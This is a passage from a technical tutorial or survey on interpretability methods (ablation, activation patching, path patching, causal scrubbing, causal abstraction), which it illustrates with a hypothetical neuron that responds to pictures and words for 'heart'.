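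Even values taken from real inputs can combine into an unnatural pattern of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. Such a pathway can even produce the behaviour that the researcher predicted.

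### Keeping only the circuit

Instead of removing a circuit, one can remove everything else. Write m(M) for the full model's average score on a task, m(C) for its score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) for its score when they ablate everything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

faithfulness(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

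If the full model scores 8, the circuit 6.5 and the fully ablated model 2, faithfulness is (6.5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.75. Without subtracting the ablated model's score, it would be 6.5 / 8 ≈ 0.81, which counts points the model scores even with no working components. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that lower the score. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, therefore measures a circuit's performance separately from how closely it matches the full model.

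A faithful circuit can omit half the mechanism. Suppose a heart neuron has a picture branch and a word branch, and either can fully activate it. If a researcher tests the neuron on drawings of hearts captioned "heart", the picture branch alone reproduces the whole response. Its faithfulness is therefore 1, and the researcher may never notice the word branch.

A completeness test is meant to detect when a circuit leaves out other parts of the network that can do the task. In one version, researchers ablate the circuit, leave everything else running, and substitute the resulting score for m(C) in the formula. A complete circuit should give 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. The picture branch gives 1, the worst possible value, because the word branch can still do the whole task.

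Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a stricter version, along with a third criterion. With F for the average score, they require

completeness: | F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) | is small for every subset K of C

minimality: for every component v in C, some K exists for which | F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K) | is large

A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model when any set of components is removed from both. It is minimal if each of its components affects its behavior under some condition, even if other components normally compensate when that one is removed.

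Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses in the Mary-and-John sentences. The full model scored the right name 3.56 logits higher than the wrong one (a logit is a model's score for a possible next word), and the circuit's result differed by 0.46, or 13%. A cruder circuit that left out several kinds of head differed by only 0.1, but knocking out whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. The better circuit passed those tests, but when the researchers searched for subsets whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09 logits. Nobody can check every subset of a circuit of realistic size, so a claim of completeness holds only for the subsets that someone has tested.

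Keep-only tests also depend more on the replacement value than removal tests do, because they replace most of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a circuit from a transformer gave results within seven points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping the circuit and replacing everything else preserved 33% of predictions with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

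### One detector that looks like two

A single dissociation occurs when damage to some components harms one task and spares another. A shared detector can also give this result, so a single dissociation does not prove that the components belong to the first task.

Suppose a heart neuron fires whenever its total input reaches 5. Its input comes from a single pool of units that all respond to both pictures and written words. A picture of a heart produces an input of 10 and the written word produces 6, perhaps because the training images contained more hearts than the word "heart". Removing 30% of the units reduces these inputs to 7 and 4.2, so the neuron still fires for every picture but no longer fires for the word. Somebody who expected to find text components would conclude that they had removed them, even though removing any other 30% would have had the same effect. The same false result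 occurs whenever more than a sixth but no more than half of the units are removed.

The researcher could expose the error by matching the inputs, fading the pictures until they also drive the pool to 6. Detection would then fail for both pictures and words. Reporting the neuron's activation instead of a yes or no would also help, because it would show that both responses fall by the same 30%.

For CLIP, Liu and colleagues' random-head control partly addresses this worry. Removing random late heads hurt ordinary recognition more than removing the chosen heads did, so ordinary recognition isn't robust to every removal of that size.

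Comparing the effects of removing different circuits is a more direct control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five language models, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. They then measured how much performance on each task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed the other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a transformer layer that contain its neurons), the average difference between the two drops was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Removing these circuits often did more damage than removing random sets of components of the same size, so the circuits were important, but about as much to other tasks as to their own.

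Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but far less stable. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks under the same method. The exclusive parts of the coarser circuits were no better at singling out a task, except for addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

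All six tasks used token text, so the results don't cover images, but the same control applies. Someone who removes the text components of the heart neuron should also, in a separate test, remove those of another neuron, such as a star neuron. If the response to the word "heart" falls by as much in both tests, the first removal damaged the network's processing of text in general.

### Why double dissociation is better evidence

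In the shared-pool example, indiscriminate damage cannot make the network fail on pictures while it still detects words. Pictures activate the pool more strongly, so losing enough units to bring the response to pictures below 5 also brings the response to words below 3. A double dissociation therefore rules out the explanation that one task is merely more fragile.

A double dissociation, in which removing one group of units stops the detector responding only to pictures and removing another stops it responding only to words, doesn't prove that the circuits are separate. Suppose the units feeding the detector form two groups, A and B, and every unit responds to both pictures and words. A picture gets 6 from A and 2 from B, and a word gets 2 from A and 6 from B, so each totals 8 and passes the detector's threshold of 5. Without A, pictures score 2 and words score 6, so the detector responds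 only to words. Without B, the scores are reversed and it responds only to pictures. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the two groups differ only in how strongly they respond to each form.

Neuropsychologists had described some patients who had trouble reading abstract words and others who had trouble reading concrete ones, and many took this double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced the same pattern in a trained network that used two sets of connections for both kinds of word. Feed-forward connections carried activity from the letters towards the meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back so that the network could settle on a meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words. As McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas*, this allowed the network to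 use the recurrent connections more effectively for concrete words, while it depended more on the feed-forward connections for abstract ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mostly impaired concrete words.

The lesions revealed a real division in Plaut's network and would have misled only someone who labelled its two sides "abstract" and "concrete". The same mistake could happen with CLIP. If some channels carry fine strokes and others carry broad shapes, small print will depend more on the first and photographs more on the second. Damaging each set in turn would then dissociate words from pictures, even though no part of the network is specific to text. Testing the damaged network on hearts drawn in thin lines and words in huge block letters would show whether the channels divide text from images or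 fine strokes from broad shapes.

Other critics attribute some double dissociations to chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that these were the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random often enough, a few lesions will badly impair one task and a few will badly impair the other. The random head sets of Liu and colleagues also varied, and the best did much better than the average. A double dissociation between two lesions picked from hundreds is weak evidence unless it reappears on fresh inputs and exceeds what the best random lesions achieve.

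Network size also affects how easily a dissociation can arise by chance. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* examines small networks trained on two tasks and discusses whether their dissociations would scale up to networks of realistic size. In a network with ten units, removing three can easily damage one task more than the other by chance. With ten thousand similar units, such differences average out, so chance is a poorer explanation for a dissociation caused by large random lesions in a large model. It remains a good explanation when the model relies heavily on a few attention heads.

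Chater concluded that, as a general principle, double dissociation can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) used models of spelling with blurred internal boundaries to argue that lesion data can still be informative when networks are less modular. The two positions are compatible. A double dissociation supports separate parts to the extent that it would be unlikely under rival explanations, and we can find out how unlikely by modelling each of them. The absence of a double dissociation doesn't rule out separate parts, since Saha and colleagues got a score of zero from neurons specialised for two tasks that share no computation.

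### Spare parts and logic gates

Either of the heart neuron's two branches, picture or word, is enough to activate it. If an image shows a drawn heart with the word "heart" underneath, removing only one branch leaves the neuron active because the other still responds. An experimenter who uses only such images will conclude that neither branch matters, although the neuron needs the picture branch when the drawing appears alone and the word branch when the word appears alone. Testing with ordinary photographs carries this risk because a thing and its name often appear together, as on shopfronts and packaging.

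Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, which sorts the connections leading into a component into three kinds. In an AND gate, the component needs all of its inputs, so removing one has the same effect as removing all of them. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

Using two procedures together can distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one connection at a time. It finds AND and ADDER connections, because losing any one of them changes the output, but it can miss OR connections, because the others can maintain the output. Denoising starts from a run on a corrupted input and restores one connection at a time. It finds OR and ADDER connections but can miss AND connections, because restoring only one of them doesn't restore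 the output. Chen and colleagues therefore label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

For the heart neuron, noising would start with the drawn heart and its caption and would reveal neither branch. Denoising would start with a drawn star above the word "chair". Restoring either branch to its activations for a heart would switch the neuron on, so denoising would reveal both branches.

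Chen and colleagues checked their labels on GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same component. One cut did about as much harm as two for AND gates, but little harm for OR gates. For ADDER gates, two cuts did clearly more harm than one. On three language tasks, removing the circuits found by combining both procedures hurt the model more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less. OR gates drew almost entirely on heads with the same function, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions.

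The AND, OR and ADDER labels depend partly on how the search is done. If noising finds many more connections than denoising, ADDER connections get labeled as AND gates, so the researchers kept the two circuits about equal in size. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so it is unwise to treat a count of OR gates as a fact about the network. The scheme also has no label for a component that responds to either input alone but not to both together.

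A label such as ADDER or OR also depends on what is measured. The last addition in CLIP's residual networks, y = ReLU(r + c), is an ADDER by construction whenever r and c are both positive. If a later decision depends only on whether y exceeds some threshold, and r and c each exceed it alone, the same two connections act as an OR gate for that decision.

### When other components take over

Both branches of an OR gate are active before anyone intervenes, but in some networks, components change what they do after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads, which copy the right name into GPT-2 small's answer, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had taken over. Of the eight most influential, four had closely resembled Name Movers before the knockout, and the other four had behaved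 differently.

McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation when language models recalled facts. After they disabled one attention layer, the effect of another increased. This is puzzling because models don't lose layers in ordinary use, so they have no need to compensate. Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

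*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much later components compensate when a head is removed. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. If removing it lowers the model's preference for that answer by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. This number can also be negative, meaning that later components contribute less to the right answer than before. The study treats that as breakage, which a poorly chosen replacement for the head's output could cause.

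These studies used text supplied as tokens, so they don't show whether the image encoder of a vision-language model compensates in the same way when it reads rendered words. Such compensation could explain the null result in InternVL3.5. If it does, some of the untouched heads should contribute more to the answer after the suppression than before, and suppressing them too should impair reading. If InternVL3.5 instead spreads reading over many heads from the start, no particular head should contribute more, and accuracy should fall gradually as more heads are suppressed.

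### Intervening on two sets at once

If two sets of components are separate modules, intervening on both should produce roughly the sum of their individual effects. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers typed questions about images. The test used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which in this case had 32,768 features. The images showed coloured shapes on a grid, and the seven types of question about them included counting and relative position.

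Zhou selected one set of features that separated a type of question from the others and another that separated complex reasoning from plain captioning. He then rescaled the selected features at the image patches:

h′ = h + Σ (s − 1) zᵢ fᵢ

Here h is the original activation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, fᵢ is its direction and s is the scale. Doubling the first set (s = 2) raised accuracy on the test questions by 0.37 points and changed 11.4% of the answers. Intervening on both sets together lowered accuracy by 1.71 points and changed 14.9% of the answers. On NLVR2, an outside benchmark of questions about photographs, intervening on the first set alone raised accuracy by 2.54 points, while intervening on both lowered it by 6.29. Zhou concluded that the two sets interfere and that such features aren't modular. He noted that the sets' average directions are partly opposed, with a cosine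 similarity of −0.33.

The two interventions differ in direction as well as in the number of sets. Zhou used s = 0.5 for the combined set to keep the overall change equal in size. By his formula, a scale of 2 adds each feature a second time and a scale of 0.5 removes half of it, so the experiment compares strengthening one set with weakening both. Weakening useful features should hurt performance even in a perfectly modular network, and Zhou's ablations suggest that these features are useful, since zeroing the first set changed 57% of answers and zeroing both changed 77%. Halving the first set alone and doubling the combined set would separate the effect of weakening features from the effect of combining the sets.

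The benefit from the first set is also small: 0.37 points, or about two questions in 600. The same intervention lowered accuracy by 1.30 points in InternVL3.5. The sets represent types of reasoning, not modalities, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether image and text features interfere. The design is still worth reusing, because someone who claims that a heart neuron has separate picture and word parts should be able to predict what happens when both are damaged at once.

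### What each account predicts

The table at the end of this section applies these ideas to the heart neuron, with words shown as rendered text. "Kept" means that the neuron still detects a heart. The predictions assume counterfactual replacements and a neuron that either a picture or a word alone can activate. The predictions for partial lesions use the earlier numbers, in which pictures drive the shared detector to 10, words to 6, and the threshold is 5.

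Removing components can distinguish a shared detector from separate image and text circuits that join late only if the components are in the middle layers. Even there, separate circuits can look like a shared detector if the researcher removes parts of both at once. A set of components whose removal abolishes both responses therefore counts as shared only if it can't be split into one part that affects only the response to images and another that affects only the response to text.

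Ablations with these three inputs cannot distinguish separate image and text circuits that join late from an accidental mixture of a spelling detector and a detector for red, rounded shapes, because both produce the same pattern. Telling them apart requires control inputs such as "hearth" and a red balloon. Backup components can cause the opposite error by hiding a real text branch until researchers remove the backups as well.

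| Account | Components removed | Picture only | Word only | Picture and word together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, late join | Picture branch | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Two detectors, late join | Word branch | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Two detectors, late join | Both branches | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Two detectors, with backups for words | Word branch | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Two detectors, with backups for words | Word branch and backups | Kept | Lost | Kept |
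| Shared detector, two input routes | Early picture route | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Shared detector, two input routes | Early word route | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Shared detector, two input routes | 30% of the shared code | Kept (7) | Lost (4.2) | Kept (at least 7) |
| Shared detector, two input routes | 60% of the shared code | Lost (4) | Lost (2.4) | Kept if the two drives add up (6.4), otherwise lost |
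| Shared detector, two input routes | All of the shared code | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Accidental mixture | Detector for red, rounded shapes | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Accidental mixture | Spelling detector | Kept | Lost | Kept |

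## What does exchanging activations add, and how can it mislead?

Ablation shows whether a network depends on a component, but not what information the component carries. Suppose removing some middle-layer components stops a network from recognising both drawn hearts and the word "heart". Those components may hold one code that serves both forms, or two unrelated codes that occupy the same neurons. Activation patching can help distinguish these cases, because it copies activations recorded on one form into a run on the other and tests whether the network can use them there.

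### Moving a word into a picture

Some vision-language models answer typed questions about images. A researcher might want to test whether such a model represents the typed word "cat" (token text) the same way as a picture of a cat.

1. Show the model a picture of a heart and ask it to name the thing. It answers "heart".
2. Ask the same question with the typed word "cat" in place of the picture, and store the activations at that word after some layer.
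3. Repeat the run on the picture, but overwrite the activations at the heart's image patches with the stored ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the answer has changed to "cat".

If it has, the later layers can use a word's activations where they normally receive a picture's, as we would expect if words and pictures shared a code. But language models are good at repeating words from their context, and this one might be copying "cat" from the inserted activations. Asking "What sound does it make?" makes copying a less likely explanation, because the right answer is then "meow". The researcher should also try the reverse, inserting activations from a picture of a cat in place of the typed word "heart". The layer and position matter too. Just before the output, the activation at the last token mostly encodes the word the model is about to produce, so success there would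 show little more than a shared vocabulary for the model's answers.

If the answer stays "heart" or turns into nonsense, the model may have separate codes for pictures and words, or it may have a shared code that the patch failed to transfer.

Activations are hard to exchange between text and images because an image usually takes up many more token positions. *Through the LENS* (2026), which maps regions of activation space in vision-language models, reports that image tokens typically outnumber text tokens about tenfold. A drawn heart might cover 40 patches, while "cat" is a single token. Copying the activation for "cat" into one patch leaves 39 patches of heart. Copying it into all 40 produces a pattern that no picture of a cat would, since a real cat has ears in some patches and paws in others. Researchers can avoid this problem by exchanging activations at a position that both prompts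 share. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) exchanges attention outputs at the last token, and Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, use a punctuation-like delimiter to carry a task from text examples to an image. These positions hold a summary of the prompt, so a successful exchange is evidence that text and images share a summary, but not that the word and the patches share a code.

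Activations from images and text can also differ in size, and their averages differ because the two occupy separate regions (the modality gap). Suppose each activation is two numbers. The first is 10 for every image and 0 for every word. The second is positive for cats and negative for hearts, with a size of 3 in images and 1 in text. A picture of a heart is then (10, −3), a picture of a cat is (10, 3) and the word "cat" is (0, 1). If later layers respond to an image position only when its first number is close to 10, inserting (0, 1) there has no effect, even though the second number separates cats from hearts in both images and text.

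The researcher can correct for this by inserting

h′ = μ_image + s · ( h_word − μ_text )

where h_word is the word's activation, the two μ terms are the averages for each modality over many concepts, and s is the ratio of the typical distances from those averages. In the example, the averages are (10, 0) and (0, 0) and s is 3, so h′ is (10, 3), exactly the picture of a cat. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) takes a related precaution when it compares images with captions: it subtracts the average similarity of mismatched pairs, separately for each layer.

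Success after this correction supports a weaker claim than success without it. It shows that the two modalities arrange concepts alike, but not that the model treats the uncorrected word like a picture. The researcher should compute the averages and s from concepts other than hearts and cats, so that the correction can't supply the answer.

Differences in processing depth can also cause a mismatch. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moves activations from earlier layers into later ones in PaliGemma2-10B. Visual activations from the early layers raised the measured logit from 12.84 to 16.35, while early text activations lowered it to −3.86. Text activations from the middle layers lowered it by only 0.21. The model's loss was already high before patching, so the gain for images should be treated with caution, but the drop for text is large. Exchanging activations at the same layer may therefore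 pair a fully processed image representation with a partly processed text one, so it is worth trying several combinations of source and target layer.

The table lists controls for the patch from "cat" into the picture of a heart.

| What the researcher inserts | Expected answer if the method works and the code is shared | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat, into the picture of a heart | "cat" | The patch fails even within images, so a cross-modal failure is uninformative |
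| Typed "cat", into the typed word "heart" | "cat" | The chosen layer or token doesn't carry the word's identity |
| Typed "cat", uncorrected | "cat" | Separate codes, or a mismatch in position, size, average or depth |
| Typed "cat", with average and size corrected | "cat" | Separate codes, or a mismatch in position or depth |
| Typed "violin", treated in the same way | "violin" | If "cat" becomes likelier too, the effect isn't specific to cats |

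Comparing with an unrelated concept matters most when the patch changes the model's scores without changing its answer. Suppose the model normally scores "cat" 4 logits below "heart", and inserting "cat" reduces the difference to 1. If inserting "violin" reduces it to 1.5, then 2.5 of the 3 logits came from disrupting "heart", and only 0.5 came from adding "cat".

The same test works in CLIP's image encoder with text rendered as an image. The researcher records activations on an image of the word "cat", inserts them into a run on a drawing of a heart, and checks which caption best matches the result. Both inputs are images, so their patches form the same grid, though the letters and the drawing may fill different parts of it. Both versions of the test differ from Nikankin and colleagues' subcircuit swaps, which exchange the choice of which components to keep, not the activations.

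### Following a single route

Patching a component affects everything that depends on it, so the result doesn't show which connection mattered. Path patching exchanges an activation only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure how one attention head in GPT-2 small affects another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes through a network.

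Their example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, with skip connections around both:

y = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times because there are four routes to the output. Giving each route its own copy of the input turns this into

y = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The researcher can now change x₃ alone, which tests the route through f₀ and then f₁ while leaving the direct contribution of f₀ unchanged.

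To score a hypothesis about which routes matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed a different input into all the routes that supposedly don't. The average change in the output is the unexplained effect. They compare it with the total effect, which is the average change when every route receives the different input:

proportion explained = ( 1 − unexplained effect / total effect ) × 100%

If changing every route shifts the heart neuron's activation by 8, and changing only the supposedly irrelevant routes shifts it by 2, the hypothesis explains 75% of the change.

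In CLIP's "you" unit, for example, path patching could change what an earlier channel sends over the skip connection without changing what it sends to the convolutional branch. For the heart neuron, a researcher could show the network the word "heart" and replace the letter detectors' activations with those produced by "chair", but only on the connections into the supposed word branch. If the neuron still responds, the word must be reaching it by another route, perhaps through components the researcher had assigned to pictures.

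A simple circuit diagram may omit most of what happens in the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, in which a language model repeats a sequence from earlier in the text, such as completing "N" with "athan" in a passage about Nathan. In this account, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a head in the next layer uses those records to find the earlier match and copy what followed. In a two-layer transformer, the routes in this account explained 28.2% of the effect of the copying heads. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%.

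### Writing the split as a test

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis is a simple computation whose steps correspond to parts of the network. The test randomly replaces every activation that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. A component matched to a step may take its activation from any input that gives the same result at that step. A component that supposedly doesn't matter may take its activation from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, drawing new inputs as it goes. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

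The hypothesis that the heart neuron combines two separate detectors suits this test well. In this example, every input is an image with a drawing in the upper half and a rendered word in the lower half. Under the hypothesis, the picture branch computes whether the drawing is a heart, the word branch computes whether the word is "heart", and the neuron responds if either answer is yes. For a drawing of a heart above the word "chair", the test permits the following replacements.

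| Part of the network | Images that may supply its activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picture branch | Any image with a drawn heart, whatever the word | Heart above "heart" |
| Word branch | Any image whose word is not "heart", whatever the drawing | Star above "lamp" |
| Other inputs to the neuron | Any image | Star above "heart" |

The neuron then computes its response from this mixture. The researcher repeats this for many images of all four types (a heart in both forms, in either one alone, or in neither). The split hypothesis fails if the neuron stops responding to images that contain a heart in either form, or starts responding to images that contain none.

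The same test can expose an accidental mixture. The word "hearth" counts as "not heart", so the test can put its activation into the word branch for an image of a drawn star. If the neuron then fires, the word branch is detecting letters that the two words share. This only works if the image set includes "hearth". An image of a red balloon can test the picture branch in the same way.

In the previous section's example of a double dissociation without separate circuits, a drawn heart gets 6 from group A and 2 from group B, the word gets the reverse, and the neuron fires at a total of 5. Suppose someone labels A the picture branch and B the word branch, then scrubs an image that contains neither form. A may take its activation from a star above the word "heart", and B from a heart above the word "chair". Each contributes 2, so the total rises from 0 to 4. This is still below 5, so the neuron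 correctly doesn't fire. It gives the right yes or no for every permitted replacement, so the false hypothesis passes. If the threshold were 3, the double dissociation would look the same, but the neuron would fire for this image with no heart in it, and the hypothesis would fail.

Measuring the neuron's total input instead of a yes or no removes this dependence on the threshold, but the researcher must compare each image's total before and after scrubbing. If the four types of image are equally common and the contributions are additive, the average total is 8 both before and after, because the total rises for images with neither form and falls for images with both, and these changes cancel. The average absolute change is 1.5, which reveals the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about the same kind of cancellation in path patching.

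Passing the test shows that the two branches carry separate information at the point where they join, but they may still share components. The procedure in effect gives each branch its own copy of everything that feeds into it, so an edge detector that serves both drawings and letters doesn't cause a failure. A pass also means more when the hypothesis permits many replacements. A hypothesis that treats every detail of every input as important permits none, so it passes automatically. Redwood Research acknowledges that its test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

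### Matching the network to an algorithm

Causal scrubbing exchanges activations that should make no difference, but one can also exchange activations that should make a particular difference. This is the idea behind causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for explaining networks by simpler algorithms. An algorithm describes a network well if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

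The algorithm answers no for an image of a star above "chair". Its answer changes to yes if its picture variable is set to the value it has for a heart above "lamp". If the network's picture branch holds that variable, replacing the branch's activation on the first image with its activation on the second should make the neuron fire. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

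Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers using the early methods had to choose which matches between parts of the network and variables in the algorithm to test, and a bad choice could miss structure that was there. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that a few of the new coordinates hold the variable. Training adjusts the rotation until exchanging those coordinates makes the network's output agree with the algorithm's.

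When one direction v, of length 1, holds the variable, exchanging it between a source A and a target B means computing

h_B′ = h_B + ( v·h_A − v·h_B ) v

This works for the two neurons from the first section that carry the sum and the difference of the picture and word signals. Let each signal be 1 when its form of the heart is present and 0 otherwise. A heart above "chair" gives (1, 1), and a star above "heart" gives (1, −1). Exchanging only the first neuron's activation would change nothing, since it is 1 in both cases. With v = (1, 1)/√2, putting the first input's component along v into the second gives (2, 0). A heart above "heart" would produce the same activations, so the exchange has moved the picture signal without changing the word signal.

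### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

A search over directions can also find one that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we exchange activations along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two neurons. With a target of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, so the exchange looks like a perfect success even though v leaves out the third neuron. The output changed only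 because variation in the first neuron activated the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Exchanging activations along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Exchanging the entire layer's activations increased the preference by 8%. The same three tests on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

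They argue that such directions are likely to exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they found an even stronger one after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A search of the middle layers for a direction shared by pictures and words could therefore find one in a layer that isn't used to recognise either.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that representations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a test that penalises this will reject good explanations. In the toy network, such a test makes even the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), look illusory, though everyone agrees it is the right one. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging activations along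 this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remainder to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define an exchange with a vector of that length, and the rescaled remainder moves the output all the way to 5. But so does the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test is sound. In GPT-2, the effect collapsed in the MLP layer but not in the residual stream, which is better evidence that the test detects something real.

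Wu and colleagues also question whether there was much effect to explain. Exchanges along the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself. That is reasonable for an attention head in a known circuit, but a partial shift is weak evidence when nobody knows whether the component takes part at all.

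In experiments on factual recall, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues also reply that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and that researchers should learn from many pairs and test on others. This objection doesn't apply to the Mary-and-John experiment, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing. Testing on held-out examples therefore doesn't rule out a dormant pathway on its own.

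Both groups in the dispute found that a direction in the residual stream works well on the Mary-and-John task, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% to 75%. The residual stream is also a sensible place to search first for the heart neuron, since nothing computed earlier at that position can bypass the exchange. A researcher who finds a shared direction in an MLP layer should also exchange the whole layer's activations and repeat the test without the disconnected part. If the effect disappears in both tests, a dormant pathway is the likelier explanation, though the layer could also contain real signals that normally cancel.

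### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and some features may not lie along straight directions. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. Each layer must preserve all information about the input and be able to produce every possible output, the inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

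The reason is that a flexible map can compute the algorithm's answer itself. If a layer's activations still determine the whole input, the map can compute the answer from them and then write in whatever activations make the network produce it, without relying on how the network normally solves the task.

The experiments go further than the theorem, since they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested sentences like those about Mary and John, using a reversible neural network as the map. Their algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With this map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights at 100% interchange accuracy, at every size they tried. After full training, the match was less exact in the two smallest models, which never learned the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training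 step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training.

With a map this flexible, "separate picture and word detectors" and "one shared detector" could both fit the heart neuron perfectly, so the scores couldn't show which is right. Restricting the map to rotations helps. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Their accuracy sometimes exceeded that performance, however, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Using a linear map also assumes that the network encodes any split linearly, so the test would miss a split encoded nonlinearly.

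The other safeguard is to test the map on concepts held out of its training. The flexible maps generalised to new sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from training, so for hearts, testing on new drawings and new fonts is not enough. The researcher should learn the map on other concepts, such as cats, stars and keys, and then test it on hearts. This tests for a general division between pictured and written forms, so a failure could also mean that the network represents hearts differently from other concepts. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and with the rival algorithm in place of the favoured one, shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

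These safeguards don't replace the checks for dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues used a linear search to find a misleading direction in GPT-2, and the direction still worked on names that weren't used in the search.

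## Do vision-language models use different circuits for the same task in pictures and in words?

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to explain why accuracy differs between pictures and typed words, so they compared the circuits for each in Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma-3 counts typed objects correctly 89.3% of the time but pictured objects only 73.4% of the time, and most of the other tasks show a similar gap. Separate circuits might explain the gap.

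### Five tasks in two forms

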